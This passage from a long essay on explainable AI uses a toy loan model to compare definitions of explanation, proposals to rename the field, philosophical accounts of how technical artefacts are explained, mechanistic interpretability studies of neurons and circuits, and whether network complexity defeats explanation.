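Kim thinks DARPA should have adopted the stricter standard, because AI is a machine based on scientific technology. This is a good reason for engineers to look for causes inside the network, but it is less clear that it determines what explanation a refused applicant should receive.

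### Defining the term

An obvious remedy is to agree on a definition. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, notes that several recent approaches to XAI use counterfactual theories such as the philosopher James Woodward's, in which explaining something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Applied to a program b that received the input x₁, Woodward's definition requires a general rule G and a second input x₂ such that

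G(x₁) ≈ b(x₁), G(x₂) ≈ b(x₂), and b(x₁) ≠ b(x₂)

In words, the rule has to be roughly right about the actual case and about at least one other case that came out differently.

LIME's narrow formula, 1 + income − 3·debt, passes this test. It gives 0.1 for the refused applicant and 0.5 for someone with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.4, the same scores as the loan model. A bare ranking ("debt mattered most, then income") fails because it doesn't predict any score. SHAP's shares barely pass, and only if the letter also says which approved applicant they start from, since 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1 then gives the correct score for both applicants.

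A counterfactual on its own fails as an explanation. "With a debt of 0.35 we would have approved your loan" describes one other case and leaves the reader to guess the rule. People guess such rules all the time, but they also guess wrongly, for example by inferring a minimum income that the loan model doesn't have.

Woodward's approach also allows for degrees of depth, because an explanation that correctly answers more what-if questions is deeper. Both of these rules explain the refusal:

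- At an income of 0.6, the lender approves debts of up to 0.35.
- The lender refuses anyone whose income exceeds their debt by less than 0.25. It approves everyone else whose income and debt add up to no more than 1.

The second rule is deeper because it covers applicants at every income. It does this with a more abstract quantity, the gap between income and debt. But a rule can also be too abstract. McDonnell, in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, retells the philosopher Stephen Yablo's story of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red patches. Sophie pecks at a scarlet patch, and the best explanation is "because it was red". "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that crimson would not have worked, while "because it was coloured" wrongly suggests that blue would have. A refusal letter that gives "your finances" as the reason is too abstract in the same way as "coloured".

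Woodward's definition doesn't mention a reader, but Leue and colleagues define an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to understanding of the explanandum by a representative member of some target group, in a given context and with a given goal. If the target group can't follow the rule about the 0.25 gap, the rule isn't an explanation for them. The lone counterfactual about a debt of 0.35 is one if it helps them understand. So each sentence can count as an explanation under one definition but not the other.

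Leue and colleagues later tighten their definition to require that the information be provably correct and measurably contribute to understanding. The first requirement rules out LIME's formula for a wide neighbourhood, which gets the applicant's score wrong. The second means that a lender can't know whether its letter explains anything until it has tested the letter on readers. Leue and colleagues concede that explanations don't strictly need these extra properties, so the tightened version looks more like a standard for good explanations than a definition of the word.

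They call a system self-explainable only when it does the explaining itself. The loan model could therefore become explainable, but not self-explainable, because somebody wrote a second program that explains it. Much of what Kim dismisses as labels on a closed box could count as explanation if the labels were correct.

Páez calls the search for a consensual or stipulated definition unworkable and arbitrary, and doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions. The opposite verdicts give this some support. But "arbitrary" seems too strong, because a lender that announced either definition would at least have told applicants what kind of explanation to expect.

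### Accepting several kinds

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, accepts that people want different things and names four kinds of explanation. Yao distinguishes them by whether a request is about the model's mechanism or its social setting, and whether it is about a particular case or the general pattern. The last column of the table applies each kind to the loan model.

| Kind | Purpose | Examples from Yao | For the loan model |
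|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Show which mechanisms in the model contributed to one output | LIME, Shapley values, saliency maps (pictures marking the parts of an image that mattered) | h1 and h2 were both 0.1 |
| Expectation | State how the model behaves in general | Robustness guarantees, models with a simple structure | More debt never raises the score |
| Explication | Make an output understandable to a particular person | Better interfaces, tools for trying out changes | "With a debt of 0.35 we would have approved your loan" |
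| Role | Justify using the model in its position | Human review, regulation, plans for reducing risk | A loan officer checks every refusal |

The kinds of explanation differ in where someone would intervene. A developer who wants to change one output works on the trained model, while someone who wants people to understand the output works on how it is presented. No kind can replace the others. In Yao's example, a patient receives the wrong prescription. Knowing that a qualified doctor wrote it tells us about the doctor's role, but someone still has to find out whether the doctor made an error or used a faulty instrument.

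Using these terms, an applicant could object that the bank gave a diagnostic explanation when asked for a role explanation. But Yao's classification of LIME and SHAP as diagnostic is doubtful. Diagnostic explanations are supposed to expose mechanisms inside the model, and LIME and SHAP do not examine those mechanisms. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also implies that a SHAP share is not a reliable guide to where to intervene.

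Calling all four "explanations" is also questionable. A role explanation is a justification for letting the lender use the model at all, and calling it an explanation keeps part of the ambiguity that Yao wants to remove.

Yao recommends a narrower name, "AI Model Diagnostics", for methods that look into models. Yao thinks XAI methods supply only the kind of information that a flight recorder provides after an air crash, a record of the plane's state in its last moments. To explain the accident, investigators still have to ask about the pilots, the maintenance crews and the operating rules.

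### Renaming the field

Others would change the name of the field. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) had already called the term "explanation" misleading. Páez prefers "understandable AI", mainly because XAI's accounts often fail the factivity condition. In Páez's view, people show that they understand a system by successfully using what they know about it, for example by correctly saying what would have happened in a different case. A lender can test this. An applicant who relies on LIME's narrow formula to decide how much debt to pay off will pay off too little, and so doesn't understand the model well enough for that purpose.

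The new name, "understandable AI", might not get rid of the concept of explanation. On Strevens's account, understanding requires correct explanations. Páez rejects that requirement, and also says it becomes largely irrelevant whether anyone calls the various paths to understanding "explanations". That concession is surprising in a chapter that proposes dropping the word.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, proposes the term "interpretability" and reserves "explainability" for accounts with no ambiguity, as in mathematics. The argument begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language who points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, or an animal in that position, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Demichelis thinks an image classifier is in the same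 situation as the linguist during training. If all its pictures of wolves contain snow, it may attach the label "wolf" to the snow.

The second step comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If someone wrote down a rule for using the word "wolf", people would still need to know how to apply it, and if that took another rule, they would need to know how to apply that one too. The regress ends only because people learn words by using them in particular situations. According to Demichelis, engineers turned to networks that learn from examples because they couldn't write down the rules, so it makes no sense to ask afterwards for the rule by which a network calls something a wolf.

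The first step is convincing within limits. Labelled pictures do leave open what the network has learned, although an engineer can rule out the snow hypothesis by showing the network a wolf on grass. The regress proves too much, because it applies equally to MYCIN, whose rule about round organisms is useless to anyone who can't apply the word "round", and to every explanation that one person gives another. Demichelis accepts that people can understand what others explain to them, so explaining can't require the complete absence of ambiguity. The loan model's arithmetic is also unambiguous, and the only thing that remains unclear is what h2 stands for among real borrowers.

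"Interpretability" is no clearer a term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that writers used it for competing notions, including transparency and post-hoc explanation. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, ten took it to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said "explainability" concerns a model's output and decision. This is nearly the reverse of Demichelis's usage, in which interpretation is what remains when nobody can fully explain the workings. *GFGE* (2026) differs again, using "interpretation" for the sense an individual makes of some information and "explanation" for the act of conveying sense to others.

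### Naming the goal instead

A more drastic proposal is to stop using "explainable", "interpretable" and similar terms for algorithms, because they have no precise meaning there, and to state the goal instead. People often ask for explainable models because they worry that a model will fail in new conditions or discriminate against a minority. Both worries can be investigated directly, without a theory of explanation. If the lender's files recorded sex, an auditor could change that entry on a thousand applications and count how many decisions changed. The auditor could also test the model on borrowers unlike those in its training records. *Position* makes the milder recommendation that researchers define the concrete problem well enough to specify what they are explaining and to whom.

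This works well when an explanation is only a means to something else. It works less well for the doctor who asks why children under eight shouldn't get tetracycline. That doctor wants to understand the rule, partly to recognise when breaking it would be justified, and testing the rule's accuracy would not provide that understanding. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal also needs to know what it was based on. If both state their goals precisely, they will end up asking for something much like an explanation.

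### Is the quarrel only verbal?

One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to drop the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. Without the word "explanation", Páez and Demichelis agree on a good deal. Both think XAI methods give partial accounts of opaque models and that such accounts can still help people. Their choice between "understandable" and "interpretable" looks mostly verbal.

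Kim and DARPA would still disagree, because Kim wants research into causes inside the network and DARPA wanted systems that users could understand and manage. These aims lead to different experiments. The definitions also differ in practice. A lender following Woodward would check its letter against the model, while one following Leue and colleagues would also have to test it on applicants.

The ambiguity can also lead people to false conclusions. McDonnell imagines a system that rejects a loan applicant, P, and gives P's short employment contract as the explanation. P infers that a longer contract would bring approval. But the system was trained on biased records and would have rejected P anyway because of P's ethnicity. The contract did count against P, so the statement is an explanation in the technical sense of naming a factor behind the output. P's inference relies on the everyday sense,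 in which the explanation of a refusal identifies what has to change. P could get a longer contract, reapply and be rejected again, while the bias stayed hidden. McDonnell proposes asking why the system rejected P rather than accepting P, because the contract's length alone is not enough to answer that question.

Among developers, loose use of the word usually does no harm. Gilpin and colleagues point out that engineers know the limits of their models, can run experiments, and can work from partial "explanations" while debugging. They mention that a saliency map for a cancer image may highlight the name of the hospital where the image was taken. An engineer who sees this can cover the name, run the model again and see whether the output changes, without having to decide whether the map explains the diagnosis.

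Defenders of the field's usage can reply that sciences often redefine ordinary words, and Kim concedes that this has been common throughout history. In physics, for example, holding a heavy suitcase in place does no work on it, however tiring it is. This rarely misleads anyone, because physicists share one definition and don't use it to set wages. XAI researchers have no shared definition, and they offer their results to people whose loans depend on them.

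A single definition might not prevent misunderstanding either. Statisticians define "significant" exactly, yet readers still take a significant result to be an important one. A lender could avoid the problem by describing the numbers it sends instead of calling them an "explanation". "These numbers divide the difference between your score and that of an approved applicant" is clumsier, but an applicant is less likely to mistake it for advice.

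## How are ordinary technical artefacts explained, and does that account fit trained models?

People explained machines to one another long before XAI existed, mostly without disputing what "explanation" means. Philosophers of technology have tried to work out what such explanations contain. They study technical artefacts, which are objects people make to serve a function. The loan model is a technical artefact because its developers built it to predict who will repay. It differs from a pump or a paperclip in that nobody decided what h2 should do inside it.

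### What a paperclip is and what it is for

A paperclip can be described by its structure, as a length of steel wire bent into a smaller loop inside a larger one, or by its function, as a thing for holding sheets of paper together. The first description uses terms that physics could use, and physics has no terms for goals. The second leaves open what the paperclip consists of. Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, argues that every artefact has this dual nature and that a design has to connect the two sides, by specifying the structure and showing how an object with that structure will perform the function. Kroes calls this a technological explanation.

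An explanation of an ordinary technical artefact draws on physical phenomena, the artefact's structure and what people do with it. For a paperclip, the phenomenon is elasticity. Up to a limit, steel resists bending with a force proportional to how far it is bent (Hooke's law, F = −kX). A person flexes the loops apart and slides sheets between them, and the loops press on the sheets as they try to spring back.

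This explains why the clip presses on the sheets, but not why holding sheets together is its function. Kroes illustrates this with the Newcomen engine, a steam engine that pumped water out of mines from about 1712. An account of its boiler, piston and valves explains why its beam moves the pump rods up and down. If someone connected the same beam to a flywheel that drove spinning machines, the engine would have a different function, but the account of the beam's motion would be the same. So if that account implied the first function, it would imply the second too. Similarly, a paperclip on a single page can serve as a bookmark without any change in the physics of the wire.

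Words like "piston" and "valve" may already imply functions. Kroes thinks engineers could in principle replace all of them with descriptions of shapes and materials, but the gap between structure and function would remain. The moon's motion explains the tides, for example, but nobody concludes from this that making tides is the moon's function.

Reasoning in the other direction fails too. If an object x has function F, it must have certain structural properties:

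F(x) → S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x)

An object meant to hold papers together must press hard enough to stop them slipping but not so hard that it tears them. A hair clip may have both properties, but inferring from this that it is meant to hold papers would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The function also does not determine the structure, since staples and string can hold papers together too.

Engineers nevertheless connect structure and function every day. Kroes suggests they do this by turning a causal claim into a rule of action. "Sliding a clip over the sheets makes them stay together" becomes "To keep the sheets together, slide a clip over them." For someone following the rule, the clip is a means to an end and so has a function. The rule doesn't follow logically from the causal claim, but it can be very reliable.

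The loan model has the same gap. Its arithmetic explains why the applicant scored 0.1 but doesn't imply that the score is for predicting repayment. The lender's marketing department could use the same formulas to decide who receives credit card advertisements.

### Two jobs for one explanation

In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, de Ridder (2006) argues that rules of action don't single out one use of an artefact as the proper one, because other uses have them too. Swinging an electric guitar at a loudspeaker is a rational way for a rock star to smash it, but that isn't what guitars are for. There is also a rule of action for cleaning fingernails with a paperclip.

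De Ridder thinks Kroes conflated explaining when people are right to ascribe a function to an artefact with explaining how the artefact performs that function. The physical make-up of a heart shows how it pumps blood, but to establish that pumping blood is its function, biologists have to look beyond the heart, for instance at its evolutionary history. To establish an artefact's function, one has to look at its designers and users.

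De Ridder borrows a theory of function from the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. It starts from a use plan, a series of actions with an artefact that leads to some goal. Roughly, a person justifiably gives the paperclip the function of holding papers if three conditions hold:

- The person believes that the clip can hold papers when someone uses it according to the plan, and that this capacity contributes to the plan's success.
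- The person can justify these beliefs, for example from experience or from what the box says.
- The people who developed the plan chose the clip for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

This also bears on whether explanations of artefacts are normative, that is, whether they include claims about what ought to happen. A paperclip bent too far no longer grips, but it still ought to, while it would be odd to say that a pebble ought to grip. De Ridder attributes to Kroes the argument that an explanation of a function must therefore be normative too.

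De Ridder replies that the explanation can leave the "ought" to the theory of functions. An explanation of a working clip just states how it works. An explanation of a broken clip includes an "ought" derived from the clip's function, since it says that the loops should spring back and don't. This helps a repairer, who has to know how a thing should work to find out what went wrong. Customers can make such "ought" claims without any experience of the product, because they can usually rely on competent designers and have legal rights against them. An engineer may cite the explanation as grounds for ascribing the function, but this isn't circular, because the evidence for the explanation comes from observation and experiment.

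De Ridder seems right to separate the two tasks, which makes Kroes's gap look much less worrying. We never had much reason to expect that we could learn what a piece of wire stationery is for from the physics of wire. For a trained model, though, both tasks arise again for each part.

### Working down from the behaviour and up from the parts

In *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (2006), de Ridder describes two ways to explain how an artefact works. Both are mechanistic, meaning they show the causal mechanism behind a behaviour.

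The top-down strategy divides the behaviour into simpler behaviours, repeats this if possible, and then identifies the component that produces each one. It doesn't work for the wire paperclip, which has no simpler behaviours to list. It works better for a paperclip with two legs and a coiled spring. Squeezing the legs opens the jaws, the spring pushes them shut, and the jaws grip the paper.

The bottom-up strategy starts with the components, their materials and their arrangement. It shows how these produce various behaviours, and how those behaviours combine into the one that needs explaining. For the spring clip, it would derive the force on the paper from the thickness of the spring's wire, the number of turns and the length of the legs. The account of the wire paperclip in terms of elasticity is also bottom-up.

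De Ridder allows a part to have any number of behaviours and a behaviour to involve any number of parts. Each half of the spring clip, for example, serves as a lever at one end and a jaw at the other, while gripping the paper takes both halves and the spring. A top-down explanation can be good even if the person giving it knows nothing about the clip's steel. De Ridder concludes that extra detail doesn't always improve an explanation, which is another reason why printing out a model's parameters may explain so little.

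An explanation of how an artefact works has to mention human action, because artefacts do nothing useful until someone uses them. But only the physical side of the action matters. A spring clip would open just as well if a robot or a monkey squeezed it, whatever its intentions. De Ridder analyses this in terms of capacities: an object can do F if, in suitable conditions, it would do F when someone does G to it. For the clip, G is squeezing the legs and F is opening. For the loan model, G is typing in an income and a debt. Explaining why someone made the clip, or why the lender scores applicants at all, does require mentioning intentions.

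### The best explanation depends on who wants it

De Winter (2011), in *A Pragmatic Account of Mechanistic Artifact Explanation*, accepts both strategies but thinks the choice between them depends on what the person asking already knows and wants to do. De Winter's example is an imaginary wooden device that slides a box down a slope, lifts it and slides it down a second slope. Someone who needs a fireproof version can reuse the arrangement of slope, lift and slope, but has little use for knowing that the slopes are oak. If they plan to hand the slopes to one specialist and the lift to another, they don't need to know the forces either. But someone who wants to screw the device to a board does need to know that it is wooden.

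The same question can need a different answer depending on what the asker already knows. Before space travel, someone asking how the device would behave in an orbiting station would have needed an explanation of gravity and friction. Today most people have seen videos of floating objects, so they can predict without that explanation that the device would fail.

Some questions can be answered without describing a mechanism. If a spring clip works now but didn't a minute ago, the best explanation may be that somebody put the spring back. A loan applicant who was refused in March and approved in April with the same figures might want to hear that the lender retrained the model in between, which a complete account of h1 and h2 would not include.

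*Technological Understanding*, by de Jong and De Haro, focuses on the person who has the explanation. It defines technological understanding as the ability to use an artefact to realise a practical aim. This requires the artefact to be intelligible to the user, meaning that the user can recognise its characteristic consequences without operating it. An MRI scanner is intelligible to a technician who can anticipate how changing a setting will change the image, but it is a black box to most patients. Paperclips are intelligible to most office workers, who can tell without trying that a clip won't hold a hundred pages.

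A loan officer might pass part of the test for the loan model by seeing, without calculating, that extra debt never raises the score. The officer would fail another part by assuming that extra income never lowers the score, because it does when debt exceeds income and the two add up to more than 1.

### What training changes

De Jong and De Haro represent an artefact as a triple ⟨X, P, a⟩, where X is its structure, P is the phenomenon that the structure produces, and a is its direct aim, which serves some ultimate aim A outside the artefact. For the paperclip, X is the bent wire, P is the pressure, a is to hold these sheets together, and A might be to keep an office in order. A designer begins with A and looks for a triple that will achieve it. De Jong and De Haro hold that the designer needs enough causal knowledge to see how X will produce P.

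Training a model doesn't fit this description well. A fitting procedure found the loan model's numbers, so its developers got a structure that produces useful scores without first working out how it would do so. The lender's use of the model can still count as technological understanding, since it achieves an aim, but the developers seem to lack the kind of understanding that de Jong and De Haro expect of designers.

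Somebody put the coil into the spring clip to push the jaws shut, but nobody put h2 into the loan model to lower the scores of people whose income and debt add up to more than 1. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, h2 therefore has no function, because no designer selected it for that capacity and told anyone so. The whole model can malfunction by predicting repayment badly, but if h2 reflects an accident in the loan records, it isn't failing to do a job its designer gave it.

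De Ridder's strategies still work quite well despite this, because they describe behaviours rather than proper functions. An analyst working down can divide the score into a reward for income above debt and a deduction for a high total, and an analyst working up can derive both from the eight parameters. But the model has no blueprint where the analyst could look up what each part is for, as a repairer could, so in a larger model the analyst has to discover it.

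h2 might have a function after all, for either of two reasons. Houkes and Vermaas let users invent new use plans, so h2 could acquire the function of a warning sign if the lender began showing it to loan officers as one. h2 might also have a function under theories that derive an organ's function from what it contributed in the past. The fitting procedure adjusted h2's numbers in ways that reduced errors on past loans, which is at least loosely similar to natural selection and makes h2 look more like an organ than a spring.

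### Studying a model like an organism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a trained network and what each contributes to its behaviour. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) propose that researchers investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would biological organisms, not merely as technical artefacts. They call the usual approach in XAI "divide and conquer" because it matches separate methods such as LIME to separate situations, and they think its results don't explain how a system works as a whole.

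One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution could highlight the label, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

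Their main case is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The units in such networks, each of which computes a number much as h1 and h2 do, are also called neurons. The researchers studied a circuit, a group of connected neurons that work together, which detects curves. It spans five early layers and involves about 50,000 parameters. They proceeded roughly as a biologist would:

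1. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and grouped the neurons into families according to what appeared, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves.
2. They traced the curve detectors' connections back towards the input to see which earlier neurons contributed.
3. They checked the curve detectors on natural photographs. These neurons might have been responding to a few particular curved objects, so the researchers also used artificial curves, and found that changing the colour or fill made no difference.
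4. One of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following the structure they thought they had found. Its responses to the same images were highly similar.

In the resulting account, simple edge filters feed into rough lines, which build lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built copy as a severe test of this account, because the copy would probably have failed if the account had been wrong.

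Kästner and Crook discuss several objections besides the size of modern networks. Researchers may lack concepts for what a network has learned, but scientists have often had to invent concepts. A network might not divide into parts with separate roles, but Kästner and Crook consider this a matter of degree that only research can settle. The work is slow and expensive, though findings about one model may carry over to others. They also concede that knowing a model's mechanism won't be enough to predict all its effects in society.

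The most revealing objection to using biology as a model is that biologists don't understand brains very well either. Kästner and Crook answer that AI researchers have advantages: people designed and trained the network, its architecture, data and weights are all available, and researchers can run any experiment on it. This is a good answer, but it relies on the network being an artefact. The hand-built copy also relies on this, since no biologist can assemble a working visual system to check a theory of the eye.

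The two views also overlap. Biologists divide a behaviour into simpler ones and assign these to parts, which is de Ridder's top-down strategy, and de Ridder sees nothing that restricts either strategy to artefacts. So the proposal is mostly about how researchers find the explanation, and it seems right about that, because a trained network comes without a blueprint. It is less useful for deciding what the network ought to do. If a cancer classifier reads the hospital's name off the scan, researchers can still map its internal organisation like that of any other model. It counts as a failure only because its makers wanted it to detect cancer. Calling it a failure therefore requires treating the whole model as an artefact, even if its parts are best studied the way biologists study organs.

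The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats the common remark that neural networks grow like plants, whereas people build bridges. It also compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used for a long time without understanding the underlying mechanics. Kroes's history suggests that the steam engine comparison needs qualifying. Descriptions of the Newcomen engine from 1734 and 1744 trace its operation from the fire to the pump rods. Their writers had no theory of thermodynamics, and one thought steam was moist air, but they knew what every part was for. The developers of a trained network are in nearly the opposite position, since they know the exact arithmetic of every neuron but often have no idea what any of them is for.

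### Do neurons have identifiable jobs?

How far this can change depends on whether trained networks have parts whose roles people can identify. For years the evidence for such parts looked weak. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many took them as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

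Many researchers therefore looked for meaning in combinations of neurons instead of single ones, using auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the results. Early on, researchers found a combination that seemed to represent God in a model with only 512 neurons. Later, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

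Recent work has returned to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse description needs only a few active units at a time. The researchers used this result to build a procedure that traces circuits directly through the neurons.

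In October 2026 Nick Cammarata went further, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron responds to V-shaped outlines, including those of fox faces and flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata thinks neurons often begin responding during training to patterns related to those they already detect. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

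In 2023, a project that Cammarata ran at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons, and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

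The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that they aren't comparable. Even the 1.7% and 70% figures for GPT-2 XL may differ partly because of what counted as an interpretation. With 500 neurons, sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The result depends more on how someone decides that "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

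A stricter definition would have to cover what a neuron does in different contexts, because a neuron that never contributed two unrelated concepts at once could still contribute one in a recipe and an unrelated one in a contract.

Nanda also doubts that labels for neurons will give a complete picture, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another. De Ridder's distinctions help to show why. "Responds to pointed shapes" describes what triggers the neuron, the G in "would do F when someone does G to it". An explanation of how the network works also needs the F, which is what the neuron does in response, and how that combines with what the other neurons do. Similarly, "moves when someone squeezes the legs" is true of the coil in a spring clip, but it leaves out that the coil pushes the jaws shut.

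### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Suppose an analyst wants to identify the loan model's parts from its scores alone. The following formulas give every applicant the same score as the original ones:

k1 = max(0, debt − income)

k2 = max(0, 1 − income − debt)

score = 1 + income − 3·debt + 2·k1 − k2

For the refused applicant, with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, k1 and k2 are both zero, and the score is 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. The whole score comes from the rest of the formula, whereas in the original model h1 and h2 were both active and the score was the difference between their contributions. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions, because they always give the same score.

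Someone who can open the program can see which version the lender runs. But even with full access, there can be more than one correct way to say which parts are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers often identify a circuit by finding a set of parts that reproduces a behaviour when they switch off everything else. In this applicant's case the behaviour is a refusal, and h1 alone reproduces it with a score of 0.2, while h2 alone reproduces it with a score of −0.1. With both switched off, the score is 0, which is also a refusal.

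In this case, a stricter requirement narrows the choice. An applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.6 scores 0.2 and is refused, but h1 alone would give 0.8 and an approval. Only h1 and h2 together give the right decision for everybody. In trained networks, a stricter requirement may not narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple true-or-false functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

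De Winter notes that the two strategies can divide the same ordinary artefact into different components. Someone working down from behaviour treats a whole lift as one part, while someone working up from materials counts each piece of wood as a part. Both descriptions are true, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Likewise, an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour could use any circuit that correctly predicts what the change will do.

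It matters more when someone asks for the mechanism behind a particular result, as an applicant might when contesting a refusal. A lender that could choose among several circuits could report the one least likely to cause trouble, as it could with counterfactuals. People who disagree about which part of a spring clip closes the jaws can check the designer's drawing as well as the clip. h2's developers can show only the weights, the data and the fitting procedure.

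## Is a neural network too complex to be explained?

The loan model's whole calculation fits on a few lines. A network that reads medical images has millions of parameters, and many people conclude that nobody can explain what it does. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, hold that learned systems are so complex that they are very hard to explain, so people can hardly understand them. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think complexity can make a network hard to understand but doesn't make it less explainable. They hold that networks are as explainable as anything else scientists study, and that philosophers already have the theories of explanation needed. Páez wrote *Axe the X in XAI* largely to refute their view.

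### Four models of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues divide every explanation into an explanandum, an explanans and a process that connects the two. They take four models of explanation from the philosophy of science, which differ in what the explanans contains and how it leads to the explanandum.

- A deductive-nomological explanation is a sound deduction of the explanandum from premises that include at least one law, without which the deduction would fail. A steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract steel and somebody has brought a magnet close.
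- An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law, which makes the explanandum probable instead of certain. A patient has breast cancer because the patient carries a mutated BRCA1 gene, and the mutation raises the probability of the disease.
- A causal-mechanical explanation, the philosopher Wesley Salmon's model, places the explanandum in the causal structure of the world. Salmon's causal processes carry a mark or a structure continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does, and they interact when they meet and change each other. Noise cancellation works because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, interfere.
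- A New Mechanist explanation identifies the entities and activities that regularly bring something about, without gaps. For protein synthesis these include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the binding of one to the other.

Their test case is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and on 8,977 others it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories. A deductive explanation of one classification lists every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class, then derives the class from them. A causal-mechanical explanation describes the signals that pass between the network's nodes. A New Mechanist explanation treats the nodes and layers as entities and the signalling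 as their activity. The inductive-statistical explanation instead covers why the classifier is usually accurate, and it cites the training procedure and the training images.

For the refused loan applicant, the laws are the loan model's three formulas and the rule that the program refuses any applicant who scores below 0.5. The facts are an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5. The formulas give a score of 2·0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the program refuses the loan.

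### Why more complexity might not matter

Erasmus and colleagues defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making the explanation of a phenomenon more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Suppose x follows from a law L and some observations. If someone replaces L with a hundred laws that jointly entail it, x still follows by deduction, so the result is still a deductive-nomological explanation. Adding causal processes to a causal-mechanical explanation, or entities to a mechanistic one, also does not change the explanation's type. New statistical facts can make the explanandum more or less probable, but the inference is still inductive.

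So if the deduction of 0.1 from eight parameters is an explanation, so is a deduction from many more. Networks with the mammogram classifier's design have about 11 million parameters, which would take more than four months to read out at one per second. Erasmus and colleagues accept that such an explanation may be a bad one. They think understanding requires both having an explanation and something that depends on the person, such as grasping it, and that complexity can prevent a person from grasping it. On this view, the trade-off people describe between accuracy and explainability is between accuracy and understanding.

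Some philosophers object that a text that gives its audience no understanding doesn't explain anything. Erasmus and colleagues reply that explanation doesn't require understanding, although understanding requires explanation, since people learning a subject can often explain things they do not yet understand. This won't persuade anyone who defines explanation by its effect on an audience, as Leue and colleagues do. By their definition, four months of numbers explain nothing to anybody. The thesis therefore depends partly on how explanation is defined.

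If the explanations exist but people can't follow them, they need to be made easier to follow. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is more understandable. An interpretation can be local, covering fewer cases than the original. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. Somebody who cares only about positive inputs can replace "the output is |x|" with "the output is x", which is simpler and, for those inputs, exactly right. An interpretation can also approximate the original, or restate it in an equivalent but more familiar form. A decision tree, for example, can approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but for useful networks the tree tends to become so large that it is hardly easier to follow.

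Another kind of interpretation replaces an unfamiliar term with a familiar one throughout an explanation. If an explanation mentions a variable v, and someone discovers that v measures white tissue on the scan, the new explanation can mention white tissue instead. Finding out what h2 stands for among real borrowers would allow the same replacement in an explanation of the loan model. In this vocabulary, LIME and SHAP are methods of interpretation, and they presuppose an existing explanation.

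### Páez's dilemma

Páez thinks the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because something always produces the output. If an explanation is instead a text that somebody can give, the claim is false, because the text must be true (the factivity condition) and Páez denies that people can always give a true text about a deep network.

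Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading. They mention philosophers who treat explanations as physical things in the world, which would make every network explainable as soon as it exists, but they don't think people who demand explainable AI are asking for this. Their own account treats explanations as texts that scientists give, so it requires those texts to be available.

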